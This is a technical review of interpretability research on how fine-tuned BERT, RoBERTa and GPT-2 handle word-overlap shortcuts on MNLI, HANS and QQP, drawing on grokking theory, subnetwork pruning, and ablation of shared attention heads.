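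loss = ½ Σ (λᵢ − ηᵢ)² + (β/2) Σ λᵢ^(2/L)

Here ηᵢ is the strength of the feature in the data, λᵢ is how strongly the network has learned it, β is the strength of weight decay and L is the number of layers. The rank of the solution is the number of features with λᵢ above zero. With three or more layers and moderate weight decay, λᵢ can remain at zero even though learning the feature would reduce the loss, because the loss has to rise before it falls. Random variation between training batches eventually carries the network over this barrier. Since every feature has its own term, learning a second feature leaves the first in place.

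Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer linear network on data with two features. They first used stronger weight decay to put the network into a rank-1 solution. After they reduced the weight decay, the network stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly moved to rank 2. With only 25 training samples and much weaker weight decay, training error levelled off below test error for about 1,500 epochs before both fell, much as in grokking. However, a linear network cannot memorise these noisy data, so there was no memorised solution to replace.

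The long delay depended on the starting weights. From random weights, the same network reached rank 2 in about 10 epochs. The second feature does not use the first, so the result supports the idea that training keeps earlier parts, but not that later parts build on them.

Attention heads can develop in a similar way. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a single attention layer that has to find the one token in a sequence that carries a signal. At first all heads learn the average direction of the signal, which is the easiest to find. After a time proportional to the logarithm of the tokens' dimension, they start to diverge and learn further directions one after another. Some heads remain redundant. The same heads stay in use throughout, but their functions change. No head receives another's output, because the model has one layer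 and averages its heads.

A simpler version of attention, without the softmax function, is a purer case of addition. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), it activates one head at a time, and each new head learns the strongest feature not yet learned while the others stay roughly the same. Whether a network learns one feature at a time also depends on the optimiser. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that the optimiser Muon learns features in parallel when it uses the whole training set at every step, and one after another when it uses small batches. Singular learning theory offers a more general mathematical description, for networks in which many weight settings give the same function. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses it to describe learning as a series of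 transitions between qualitatively different solutions, which would fit either account.

The example closest to building on earlier parts comes from language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters during pre-training. For abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence, they took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the ability and copied them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the ability. The rest of the earlier checkpoint was unchanged, so the new patterns must have worked with parts the model had already learned. However, the experiment compares having an ability with lacking it, so it does not show how a model replaces a shortcut.

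Baherwani and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on 16 parity problems at once, each over three of 16 bits. The overall loss fell in abrupt steps, and at each step the network learned one problem. In the step the researchers examined, two attention heads were jointly responsible for the drop. A network can therefore solve several parities one after another, even if each solution displaces a memorised one.

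### What changes in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts with features that small networks trained from scratch have to learn. A head in BERT may already match repeated words or distinguish subjects from objects, so a robust solution can be quick to learn if it combines existing heads. Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on the generalising circuit being slow to learn, which could stop being true after pre-training. Some evidence about reuse comes from Sager and Aceituno, who took networks that had learned modular addition and trained them on a related task. The networks with smaller circuits learned it about twice as fast, largely by using previously unused neurons.

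The early solutions also differ. A general rule could reuse little from memorised training examples, whereas a robust solution could reuse the word matches that an overlap shortcut finds. But Merrill and colleagues found that some memorising networks had already learned a simple rule. Before their transformers grokked modular addition, they got about as many test pairs right as they could by looking up the same two numbers in reverse order among the training examples.

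A shortcut also gets some training examples wrong, whereas a memorising network fits them all. In MNLI these errors include the minority examples, and the ordinary training loss on them keeps pushing the model towards a better solution. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers a theory that suits the MNLI case better. It predicts that, as the data increase, a learner gives up a simple shortcut for a more complex feature once the improvement in fit outweighs the added complexity. The theory covers which features a network uses, but not whether the later solution keeps the shortcut's components. Varma and colleagues note that efficiency is less well defined when circuits do not fit the training data perfectly, and that their explanation assumes no intermediate circuits between memorising and generalising ones.

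Weight decay is much weaker in fine-tuning. Nanda and colleagues' optimiser shrank every weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that no longer helped reduce the training loss would fall to about 0.03% of its size over the 8,000 steps of circuit formation. With typical settings for fine-tuning BERT (a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, weight decay of 0.01 and batches of 32), such a weight would shrink by less than 5% over 20 epochs of MNLI, so weight decay could hardly remove a shortcut in that time.

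Grokking does not always need strong weight decay. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP generalised at about the same step with no weight decay, although Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not generalise without regularisation. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) tested 384 configurations of small MLPs and found a sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1.0 between those that grokked and those that did not. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits. If BERT does switch solutions during fine-tuning, the cause is more likely to be a similar bias in gradient descent, or the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong, than weight decay.

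## Pruning fine-tuned models

The grokking results show that small networks can replace one solution with another. To find out whether BERT does the same, Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for five epochs and another copy on QQP, then searched each model for subnetworks that behave like the full model. They reasoned that some of these subnetworks should be disjoint if the switching account is right. Instead, all the subnetworks they found in a model shared a small set of attention heads.

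### How the search works

The search gives each of BERT's 156 components a mask value z. A component with z = 1 works as usual, while one with z = 0 adds its average output over the training data to the residual stream, whatever the input. Earlier interpretability work suggested that replacing a component's output with its average preserves a model's behaviour better than replacing it with zero. The model's weights stay frozen, so the search can only choose among parts that fine-tuning has already produced.

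Gradient descent cannot adjust a value that is either 0 or 1. During the search, z can therefore take any value in between. Each component has an adjustable number a, and at every step (leaving out a scaling constant)

s = σ(a + noise)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second line makes z exactly 0 when s is below about 0.08 and exactly 1 when s is above about 0.92, which pushes the mask towards clear decisions. At the end, a threshold turns the remaining in-between values into 0 or 1.

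The search minimises

loss = KL + λ₁(q − q*) + λ₂(q − q*)²

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the subnetwork's label probabilities are from the full model's, and is zero when they are identical. The sparsity q is the share of components removed, and q* is its target. The search keeps adjusting λ₁ and λ₂ to increase the penalty for missing the target. For a final sparsity of 50%, the target rises steadily from zero over the first 9,000 of 9,300 steps.

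This loss rewards a subnetwork for copying the full model, including its mistakes. The examples come from the task the model was fine-tuned on, so HANS and PAWS-QQP do not affect which components stay. Because of the noise, different random seeds can lead to different subnetworks. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted this variation, which was one reason they preferred pruning to the usual circuit-finding methods. They ran the search with 12 seeds at each of two sparsities per task.

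They also masked whole heads and layers instead of individual weights. A mask over weights is flexible enough to produce behaviour quite unlike the original model's, and it would not have let them compare subnetworks head by head.

Changing a learning rate by a factor of three was enough to make the search unstable. When λ₁ and λ₂ adjusted too slowly, the search removed almost nothing until the target reached about 15%, then overshot and lost much of the model's accuracy. A poor subnetwork can therefore result from a poor search, and failing to find a small robust subnetwork does not prove that none exists.

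### Similar on MNLI, different on HANS

At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks of the MNLI model stayed within 3 points of its in-domain accuracy. Their accuracy on HANS varied widely. Bhaskar and colleagues concentrated on four kinds of shortcut-breaking pair on which the full model had made progress. On one of these, where the hypothesis is the if-clause of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"), accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetworks also differed in which kinds of pair they got right:

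| Network | Subject-object swaps | If-clause pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

This counts against the simplest version of switching, in which the model holds one shortcut and one robust solution. If that version were right, each subnetwork would either have the robust solution and do well on every construction, or lack it and do badly on all of them. The results fit a core with several extensions better, although a model with a separate solution for each construction could also produce them.

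At 70% sparsity, nearly all the subnetworks failed on almost every kind of pair that breaks the shortcut, but did slightly better than the full model on pairs where the shortcut works. They still scored 74–76% on MNLI, compared with 83.3% for the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues say that these subnetworks behave as pure heuristics. That fits their answers on HANS, but they must compute a good deal besides the shortcut to score this well on MNLI. MNLI requires telling contradictions from pairs that are neither entailment nor contradiction, and word overlap gives little help with that.

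The QQP model gave similar results at sparsities of 30% and 60%, but it generalised less well even before pruning. Bhaskar and colleagues tested it on the 8,696 PAWS-QQP pairs that are not duplicates, and the full model got only 14.8% of them right.

In another test with three seeds, accuracy on the out-of-domain pairs fell fairly smoothly as sparsity increased. No subnetwork with more than 30% of its components removed generalised as well as the full model on either dataset.

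### Nine heads in every subnetwork

Bhaskar and colleagues then counted how often each head appeared in the MNLI model's subnetworks. Nine heads appeared in all 12 at 50% sparsity and all 12 at 70%. If each of the 70% subnetworks had kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number of heads common to all 12 would have been

144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008

The true chance figure is probably even lower. The search could remove MLP layers but never did, so at 70% sparsity the roughly 109 components it removed were all heads, leaving about 35 in each subnetwork.

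The agreement extends beyond these nine heads. Heads that appeared often at one sparsity also tended to appear often at the other, with a rank correlation of 0.82. In the QQP model, the correlation was 0.74, and eight heads appeared in every subnetwork.

The same nine heads also appeared in subnetworks pruned from the MNLI model's last checkpoint before it began to generalise. Bhaskar and colleagues use this as part of their evidence that the model forms a core first and then extends it. Overlap in the finished model could not have shown that the heads were there before generalisation began.

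The nine heads are only part of S, a subnetwork that gives the shortcut's answers on its own. There are 12 such subnetworks, with about 35 heads each, and the nine heads are those they all share with one another and with the larger subnetworks. The published results do not report how much of a shortcut subnetwork a partly generalising one contains. The nine shared heads put the minimum at 9/35, or about 26%. A 50% subnetwork keeps about 66 of the 144 heads, so it would contain about 46% of a randomly chosen S on average. The high rank correlation suggests that the actual share is well above 46%, but it does not establish Bhaskar and colleagues' stronger claim that the shortcut subnetworks are subsets of the generalising ones.

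### Would switching produce the same overlap?

The chance calculation shows that the search does not pick heads at random, which is expected on either account. It would be more useful to know how much overlap the search would find in a model whose shortcut and robust solution were largely separate.

The subnetworks would probably share many heads, because every search had the same goal. Each mask had to reproduce the full model's answers on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the heads that contribute most to those answers will tend to survive every time. The pairs on which the shortcut and the robust solution disagree are too rare to affect the loss much. Suppose the finished model contained a small shortcut that handles most of MNLI and a separate, larger robust solution. A search for a small subnetwork that matches the model on MNLI would favour the shortcut whatever the seed. At 50% sparsity, the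 subnetwork would have room for the shortcut and some parts of the robust solution, so it would partly generalise while still containing the shortcut's heads.

The search procedure also favours nesting. The target sparsity rises gradually from zero, so every search for a 70%-sparse subnetwork first passes through 50%. The heads left at 70% will mostly be ones that the search would also have kept at 50%.

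The early checkpoint provides better evidence, but it has the same weakness. In-domain accuracy barely changes during the late rise, so the model may need the same heads for ordinary pairs before and after it. The nine heads would be unlikely to reappear in every subnetwork of the finished model if training had removed the shortcut, but the search could select the shortcut again if training had only suppressed it. Finding the same heads at both times is therefore stronger evidence against removal than against switching in general.

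Some heads may also be useful for almost any task. Bhaskar and colleagues' own results give some support to this, because five of the eight heads common to the QQP subnetworks are also among the nine from MNLI. Random sets of eight and nine heads would share half a head on average. But both tasks reward the same word-overlap shortcut, so the five heads could belong to a core for that shortcut, or BERT could need them to compare any two sentences.

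Li and Subramani found heads of the more general kind in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. In that model, 14 MLP layers and 3 attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks. One of the heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, a common pattern called an attention sink. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Li and Subramani regard this as preliminary evidence that the shared components do general-purpose work.

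A fairer baseline would take into account that some heads are useful everywhere. Suppose that 12 heads each had a 98% chance of surviving any given search because sentence-pair tasks in general depend on them. Then

12 × 0.98²⁴ ≈ 7

of them would appear in all 24 subnetworks on average, without having any special connection to the shortcut. The figures of 12 and 98% are invented, but they show how easily a result that is almost impossible under random choice can arise when heads differ in general usefulness. Pruning a model fine-tuned on a task with no word-overlap shortcut would give a real estimate.

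The case for a shared core therefore has to rest on what the nine heads do, which the overlap alone does not show. Several of them attend to words that occur in both sentences, and removing some of them sharply lowers accuracy on HANS.

### Effective size rises

Bhaskar and colleagues also used pruning to check whether BERT becomes effectively smaller when it generalises, as the sparse parity networks did. They measured effective size at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning, trying sparsities in steps of 5% with three seeds. Effective size stayed roughly constant on MNLI, but rose steeply on HANS and on an equal mix of the two as the model began to generalise.

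This is good evidence against the dense-to-sparse change seen in grokking, but not against a switch from a small solution to a separate, larger one. Such a switch is plausible here because working out who advised whom surely takes more machinery than checking whether the same words occur in both sentences. By contrast, computing a parity over three positions takes far fewer neurons than memorising 1,000 strings.

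The rise in effective size on HANS is weak evidence on its own. Early in training, the model fails nearly all the shortcut-breaking pairs, so a small subnetwork is enough to match it. By the end, the full model averages about 57% over the four kinds of pair, and a subnetwork must score at least 54% to come within the 3-point margin.

The mixed data are a better test. If accuracy on the mix is the average of the two accuracies, a model that scores 83% on MNLI and 0% on HANS has a mixed accuracy of 41.5%. A subnetwork that also scores 0% on HANS needs at least 77% on MNLI to come within 3 points. The 70% subnetworks, at 74–76%, would narrowly fail. The subnetwork measured early must therefore handle ordinary inference, and the later rise suggests that the generalising model needs other components, either alongside or instead of the ones it used before.

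The number of further components it needs is less certain, because the search never used HANS. Components that matter only for shortcut-breaking pairs contribute little to matching the full model on MNLI, so the search is likely to discard them. Effective size on HANS therefore measures how much of the model must be kept for a search guided by MNLI to retain the components needed for HANS. A search aimed at robust behaviour might find a much smaller subnetwork.

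There is some evidence that an ordinary fine-tuned model contains subnetworks that rely less on shortcuts. *A Win-win Deal* (2022) trained masks on a fine-tuned BERT with a debiasing loss called product of experts, which combines the subnetwork's predictions with those of a model that relies on the shortcut. This reduces the influence of examples that the shortcut already solves. Training the masks left BERT's weights unchanged, yet it produced sparse subnetworks that relied less on the shortcut. These were comparable to subnetworks from a BERT fine-tuned with the debiasing loss. Subnetworks from masks trained with the standard loss did only slightly better than the full model on HANS and PAWS. The improvement on PAWS is weak evidence of better generalisation, because the full model calls nearly every pair a duplicate and random guessing would also beat it.

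*Debiasing Masks* (2022), a similar study, used a mask trained without debiasing as its control. The masked model got 16.4% of the non-duplicate PAWS pairs right, about as low as the 14.8% for Bhaskar and colleagues' unpruned model. An ordinary mask is therefore a poor way to find any robust solution a model contains.

These findings do not show that BERT holds a separate robust solution. *A Win-win Deal* masked individual weights, which Bhaskar and colleagues avoided because it can change a model's behaviour so much. Choosing among millions of weights to minimise a new loss is a form of training, so the mask may have constructed part of the robust solution. The results also do not establish which heads the robust subnetworks share with the shortcut. They do show that whether a search finds a sparse subnetwork that generalises as well as the full model depends on the search's objective.

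### A subnetwork that does better than the full model

Subnetwork 5 got 50.2% of if-clause pairs right, whereas the full model got 33.0% in Bhaskar and colleagues' ablation table. They describe the differences between subnetworks as generalisation lost through pruning, but here removing half of the components raised accuracy by 17 points.

Part of the gap may be luck, since 50.2% is the highest of 12 scores. The subnetwork might also just answer "entailment" less often. Every shortcut-breaking pair has the same correct label, so a network can score higher by giving that label more often, without understanding the pairs any better. This second explanation is not very convincing here, because subnetwork 5 did badly on swaps, and the 50% subnetworks as a group stayed close to the full model on pairs where "entailment" is correct.

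More likely, some of the removed components had been pushing the full model towards the wrong answer on if-clause pairs. They cannot be among the nine shared heads, because subnetwork 5 contains all nine. The finished model would then contain components that work against each other, much as the switching account describes, but the nine heads would have no special role in that conflict. The core-then-extend account can accommodate this but does not predict it.

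Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment with two models other than BERT, and in both, at least one subnetwork again did better than the full model on some kind of shortcut-breaking pair. So a model that scores low on HANS can still contain a better solution that other components override.

### RoBERTa and GPT-2

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but had more pre-training, and it generalises much better after fine-tuning on MNLI. Twelve subnetworks at 50% sparsity again stayed close to the full model in-domain and differed widely on HANS:

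| Test | Full RoBERTa | Lowest subnetwork | Highest subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.5% | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| Subject-object swaps | 99.4% | 46.0% | 87.0% |
| Prepositional phrases | 93.2% | 52.2% | 86.4% |
| If-clause pairs | 83.1% | 45.6% | 79.8% |
| Clauses under a verb | 72.6% | 42.3% | 75.6% |

Eleven heads appeared in all 12 subnetworks, whereas random choice would give 0.035 such heads on average. The same heads also appeared in subnetworks from before the model generalised. Effective size again rose with generalisation.

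The replication in RoBERTa is incomplete. All these subnetworks scored above 40% on every test in the table, so they all generalise in part. Bhaskar and colleagues report no sparser RoBERTa subnetworks that follow only the shortcut, as BERT's did at 70% sparsity. The link between the 11 heads and the shortcut depends on the early checkpoint, and it assumes that the heads a model needs before it generalises compute the shortcut.

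GPT-2 fits less well. Unlike BERT, it learned to predict the next word, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned the small version, with 117 million parameters, on MNLI for 10 epochs. It generalised poorly, and if-clause pairs were the only kind of shortcut-breaking pair on which its accuracy exceeded 30%. Late in training, it also began to get worse on some pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, so they also tracked two such kinds, one with relative clauses and one in which the hypothesis is a clause introduced by "since".

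| Test | Correct label | Full GPT-2 | Mean at 40% sparsity | Mean at 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | varies | 82.0% | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| If-clause pairs | non-entailment | 47.4% | 26.9% | 33.9% |
| Since-clause pairs | entailment | 88.8% | 92.0% | 79.9% |
| Relative clauses | entailment | 100.0% | 98.1% | 85.3% |

In BERT, sparser subnetworks followed the shortcut more closely. In GPT-2, increasing sparsity from 40% to 60% raised mean accuracy on pairs that break the shortcut and lowered it on pairs that obey it. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 also learned shortcuts for spotting contradictions, and that these shortcuts are part of its core. A simpler possibility is that heavy pruning makes GPT-2 less likely to answer "entailment" to anything, which would change all three HANS scores in the observed directions.

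Twelve heads appeared in all the GPT-2 subnetworks, and effective size on the if-clause pairs rose as the model learned to handle them. A search guided by MNLI would tend to produce both results anyway. The distinctive part of the BERT finding, that the sparsest subnetworks are the ones that follow the overlap shortcut, did not hold for GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues leave open why the sparse GPT-2 subnetworks vary so much and why the model's accuracy on the easy pairs declines.

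Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a larger model. All three models have 100 to 130 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A model with many more heads has more room for separate solutions, so the results may not hold for the models in use today.

### Different fine-tuning runs keep different heads

Bhaskar and colleagues pruned only one fine-tuned BERT for each task, varying the seed of the search. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky had earlier varied the seed of fine-tuning instead. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), they fine-tuned BERT-base on nine language tasks, including MNLI and QQP, with five seeds for each task, and pruned every resulting model.

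Their method ranks components and does not learn a mask. Imagine a dial ξ that multiplies a head's output and stands at 1. The head's importance is the average effect that a small turn of the dial has on the loss:

importance = average of |∂loss/∂ξ|

Importance scores for MLP layers work the same way. Prasanna and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important 10% of heads and one MLP layer together, then heads alone and MLP layers alone. They continued as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. They set each removed component's output to zero rather than to its average. On MNLI, pruning lowered accuracy from 84% to 76%, about the same accuracy as Bhaskar and colleagues' 70% subnetworks.

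The heads that survived differed greatly between the five runs. Prasanna and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when runs agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across the tasks. A few heads survived in every run of a task and a few in none. Rogers reported that survival varied widely between runs for about 70% of heads in *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, a shorter article about the study in The Gradient.

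The importance scores explain much of the low agreement between runs. At any stage of pruning, most heads had similarly low scores, so the method could have removed any of them with about the same effect. Small differences between runs then determine which heads are removed. A low kappa may therefore mean that many heads are interchangeable for the task, or that the scores are too crude to distinguish useful heads from useless ones. It does not necessarily mean that each run learned a different solution.

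Prasanna and colleagues compared their subnetworks with others of the same size. They tested each one as pruned, and again after resetting its weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tuning it. The mean accuracies on MNLI were:

| Components kept | As pruned | After fine-tuning again |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors of pruning | 76% | 80% |
| Random selection | 64% | 79% |
| Mostly components that pruning had removed | 60% | 80% |
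| Only those that survived in all five runs | 34% | 76% |
| Other components, same number as in the previous row | 32% | 75% |

Even a subset made up mostly of discarded components learned the task well when it was fine-tuned. After pre-training, BERT could therefore learn to solve MNLI in many ways, including with components other than those a particular run relies on.

The components that survived in all five runs, which bear more directly on the heuristic core, scored 34% on MNLI without further training, no better than guessing among three labels. So a set of components can appear in every subnetwork without being sufficient for the task, or even for a shortcut. This test was harsher than any in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, because it also removed many MLP layers and because the components came from five different models and had to work together in each one. Still, the result is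 a reason not to assume that BERT's nine shared heads would compute the word-overlap shortcut if they were the only heads left.

Removing MLP layers may also explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Prasanna and colleagues found signs that heads become more important when fewer MLP layers remain. Bhaskar and colleagues' subnetworks kept all 12 MLP layers, so their nine heads are the ones that matter when none of those layers has been removed.

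Both findings can be true, because one fine-tuned model may contain a stable core while another, trained with a different seed, relies on a partly different one. But Prasanna and colleagues' results rule out treating the nine heads as a fixed property of BERT, or as the heads that any model fine-tuned on MNLI will use.

Their results also make it harder to say what the shared heads do. The QQP subnetworks shared between 52 and 55 heads with those for MNLI, and just as many with those for MRPC, which, like QQP, is a paraphrase dataset. If shared heads reflected shared ways of solving a task, the two paraphrase tasks should have shared more of them. The heads that survived in every run were also no more likely than others to show the kind of varied attention pattern that could carry grammatical information (the correlation was 0.015). Many attended to neighbouring words or to punctuation and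 separator tokens. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the overlaps may reflect shared heuristics, but they did not test this on data where such heuristics fail.

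## Ablating the shared heads

Pruning finds sets of components that are enough to reproduce a model's answers. Ablation tests whether the full model needs a particular component. The results can differ when two heads do the same job, because a pruned subnetwork must keep one of them, but the full model can lose either one without harm. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses patching to test whether heads are sufficient and ablation to test whether they are necessary.

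If the robust solution builds on the nine heads that every MNLI subnetwork kept, removing those heads should lower accuracy on sentence pairs where the shortcut fails. Removing them should not have this effect if the model has switched to a separate solution.

### What the shared heads attend to

Bhaskar and colleagues found that four of the nine heads mainly link words that occur in both sentences, such as the two occurrences of "doctor" in a subject-object swap. Both the word-overlap shortcut and a robust solution could use these matches.

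Other shared heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next token. Those in the higher layers are harder to characterise, but they often attend to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a sentence. This pattern is common in BERT. According to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), the token that BERT uses for its prediction attends most to the separator in the last layer on most tasks.

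The eight heads common to the QQP subnetworks also tend to link repeated words. The two sets share five heads: 2.3, 2.5, 4.0, 8.11 and 9.9, where 4.0 means head 0 of layer 4.

### Removing one head at a time

Bhaskar and colleagues removed the nine heads from the full MNLI model one at a time, and then removed three of them together. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent. In the last column, the hypothesis is a clause that the premise only reports, as in the premise "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" and the hypothesis "The tourists shouted".

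| Head removed | MNLI | Subject-object swaps | Prepositional phrases | If-clause pairs | Clauses under a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Average of the other 135 heads | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| 2.3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| 2.5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| 3.7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| 3.11 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
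| 4.0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| 8.2 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 31.6 | 27.5 |
| 8.11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| 9.9 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
| 10.10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing head 4.0 lowers accuracy on swaps from 86.7% to 45.4% but reduces MNLI accuracy by only 0.4 points. Removing one of the nine shared heads lowers accuracy on swaps by 10 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for the other 135 heads. Because these are averages, one of the 135 could still matter about as much as head 4.0.

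These results are strong evidence against a complete switch. The nine heads were already in every subnetwork before the model generalised, and the generalising model still depends on several of them.

It is less clear that the heads compute the shortcut. After losing heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0, the model answers "entailment" to 96.4% of the swaps, even though the correct label for every shortcut-breaking pair is non-entailment. Random guessing would be much more accurate. The ablated model therefore follows the word-overlap shortcut almost perfectly, which is odd if these heads are the parts that detect overlap. Other components may detect it too, or the model may answer "entailment" by default when it finds no conflict between the sentences. In either case, the ablation is better evidence that the model needs these heads for robust answers than that it needs them for the shortcut.

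### Is the damage superadditive?

Bhaskar and colleagues describe the damage as superadditive, meaning that removing the three heads together does more harm than the three separate drops added up. They take this as a sign that heads outside the core rely on it. Their accuracies support superadditivity on some tests only:

| Test | Sum of the three single drops (points) | Joint drop (points) | Accuracy predicted from log-odds | Actual accuracy |
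|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.1 | 2.9 | 83.2% | 80.4% |
| Subject-object swaps | 75.8 | 83.1 | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Prepositional phrases | 59.9 | 62.4 | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| If-clause pairs | 21.1 | 12.9 | 14.8% | 20.1% |
| Clauses under a verb | 40.9 | 28.7 | 5.1% | 4.7% |

The comparison of drops is meaningless for clauses under a verb, because the full model gets only 33.4% of these pairs right and no ablation could lower its accuracy by 40.9 points. On the other tests, accuracy has less room to fall as it approaches zero, which can hide superadditive damage.

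Log-odds avoid this floor. For an accuracy p, they are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

and can take any value. If each ablation lowered L by the same amount whether or not the other heads were present, the joint result would be

L(joint) = L(2.5) + L(3.7) + L(4.0) − 2 L(full)

Converting this back to an accuracy gives the predictions in the table. By this measure, the damage is more than additive on swaps and prepositional phrases, almost exactly additive on clauses under a verb, and less than additive on if-clause pairs. The floor cannot explain the if-clause result, because subtracting the three drops would leave an accuracy of 11.9%, and the actual accuracy is 20.1%.

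The evidence is weaker than the size of the drops suggests. Each HANS test has 1,000 pairs, so the excess in raw points is 73 pairs on swaps and 25 on prepositional phrases, in one fine-tuned model. The MNLI result is clearer, since removing head 2.5 or 3.7 alone slightly raises accuracy, but removing all three heads lowers it by 2.9 points. This may also be why every pruning run kept heads that the full model can spare, since there may be nothing left to replace them once the search has removed other components.

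We would expect superadditive damage if the three heads can compensate for each other, so that the model still performs well without one of them but not without all three. Such damage therefore does not by itself imply that other heads read the core's output. Less-than-additive damage would fit a chain in which head 4.0 uses the outputs of 2.5 and 3.7, because removing head 4.0 already breaks the chain. On if-clause pairs, removing head 4.0 alone leaves 21.2%, and removing the other two as well lowers this by only 1.1 points.

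### Shared heads that oppose the robust solution

Removing head 10.10 raises accuracy on if-clause pairs from 33.0% to 41.1%, and on clauses under a verb from 33.4% to 38.7%. Removing head 8.11 raises accuracy on all four kinds of shortcut-breaking pair. In the full model, these heads push some answers towards the shortcut.

A general shift away from answering "entailment" could explain the result for head 8.11. It explains the result for head 10.10 less well, because removing that head slightly lowers accuracy on swaps and prepositional phrases, where "entailment" is also the wrong answer.

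The same division appears in the QQP model. Removing head 2.5 lowers its accuracy on non-duplicate PAWS-QQP pairs from 14.8% to 9.9%, and removing head 4.0 lowers it to 3.3%. Removing any of the three highest shared heads (9.1, 9.9 and 11.6) raises accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 points.

So the "core" mixes heads that robust behaviour depends on, mostly in layers 2 to 4, with heads that work against it, in layer 8 and above. Similarly, Tigges and colleagues note that the original circuit for completing sentences with the right name includes heads that make the correct name less likely.

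Pruning would not separate the two groups, because it keeps whatever helps on MNLI. Removing heads 8.11 and 10.10 lowers the MNLI score most, by 2.3 and 1.8 points. The early heads may supply word matches to both solutions, while some late heads use those matches to push the prediction towards "entailment". The robust solution would then reuse the early part of the shortcut but have to outweigh the late part, which would only partly fit the core-then-extend account.

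### RoBERTa and GPT-2

In RoBERTa, head 6.11 has the largest effect of the 11 shared heads. Removing it lowers accuracy on swaps from 99.4% to 89.8%, and on prepositional phrases from 93.2% to 73.9%. Bhaskar and colleagues call the effects smaller than in BERT but consistent with them. The comparison depends on whether effects are measured in accuracy points or relative error, because errors on swaps rise 17-fold, from 6 to 102 per 1,000. For clauses under a verb, removing any one of seven shared heads lowers accuracy by at least 10 points, whereas removing a head outside the core lowers it by 0.8 points on average. There are exceptions here too, as removing head 5.1 raises accuracy on these clauses by 6.3 points and lowers it on if-clause pairs by 7.6.

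The effects are much more evenly split in GPT-2. The full model's accuracy on if-clause pairs is 47.4%. Removing the 12 shared heads one at a time raises accuracy in six cases and lowers it in the other six. Accuracy ranges from 34.5% without head 1.0 or head 4.9 to 57.6% without head 5.5.

Each head may mainly make GPT-2 more or less likely to answer "entailment" to any pair, which would explain these effects without the contradiction shortcuts that Bhaskar and colleagues propose. Removing a head would then move accuracy in the opposite direction on since-clause pairs, where "entailment" is correct. This happens for 10 of the 12 heads, and the two exceptions involve changes of less than one point. The GPT-2 ablations are therefore weak evidence that a robust solution builds on the shared heads.

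### Shortcut heads in other models

Removing a shortcut's heads does not always harm the robust solution. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after planting actors' names in a few of them, so that one name always appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. They traced the shortcut to a few heads in the last layers, chiefly head 11.2, which attend to the name and push the answer towards its label. Inserting a misleading name lowered accuracy by about 30 points before these heads were ablated and by 6 points afterwards. Ablation changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point.

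BERT's head 4.0 behaves very differently from the heads that Eshuijs and colleagues removed, for two likely reasons. First, word matches are useful for judging entailment, while an actor's name doesn't help to judge a review properly. Second, the heads they removed come late in the network and write almost directly to the answer, so few other components could depend on them.

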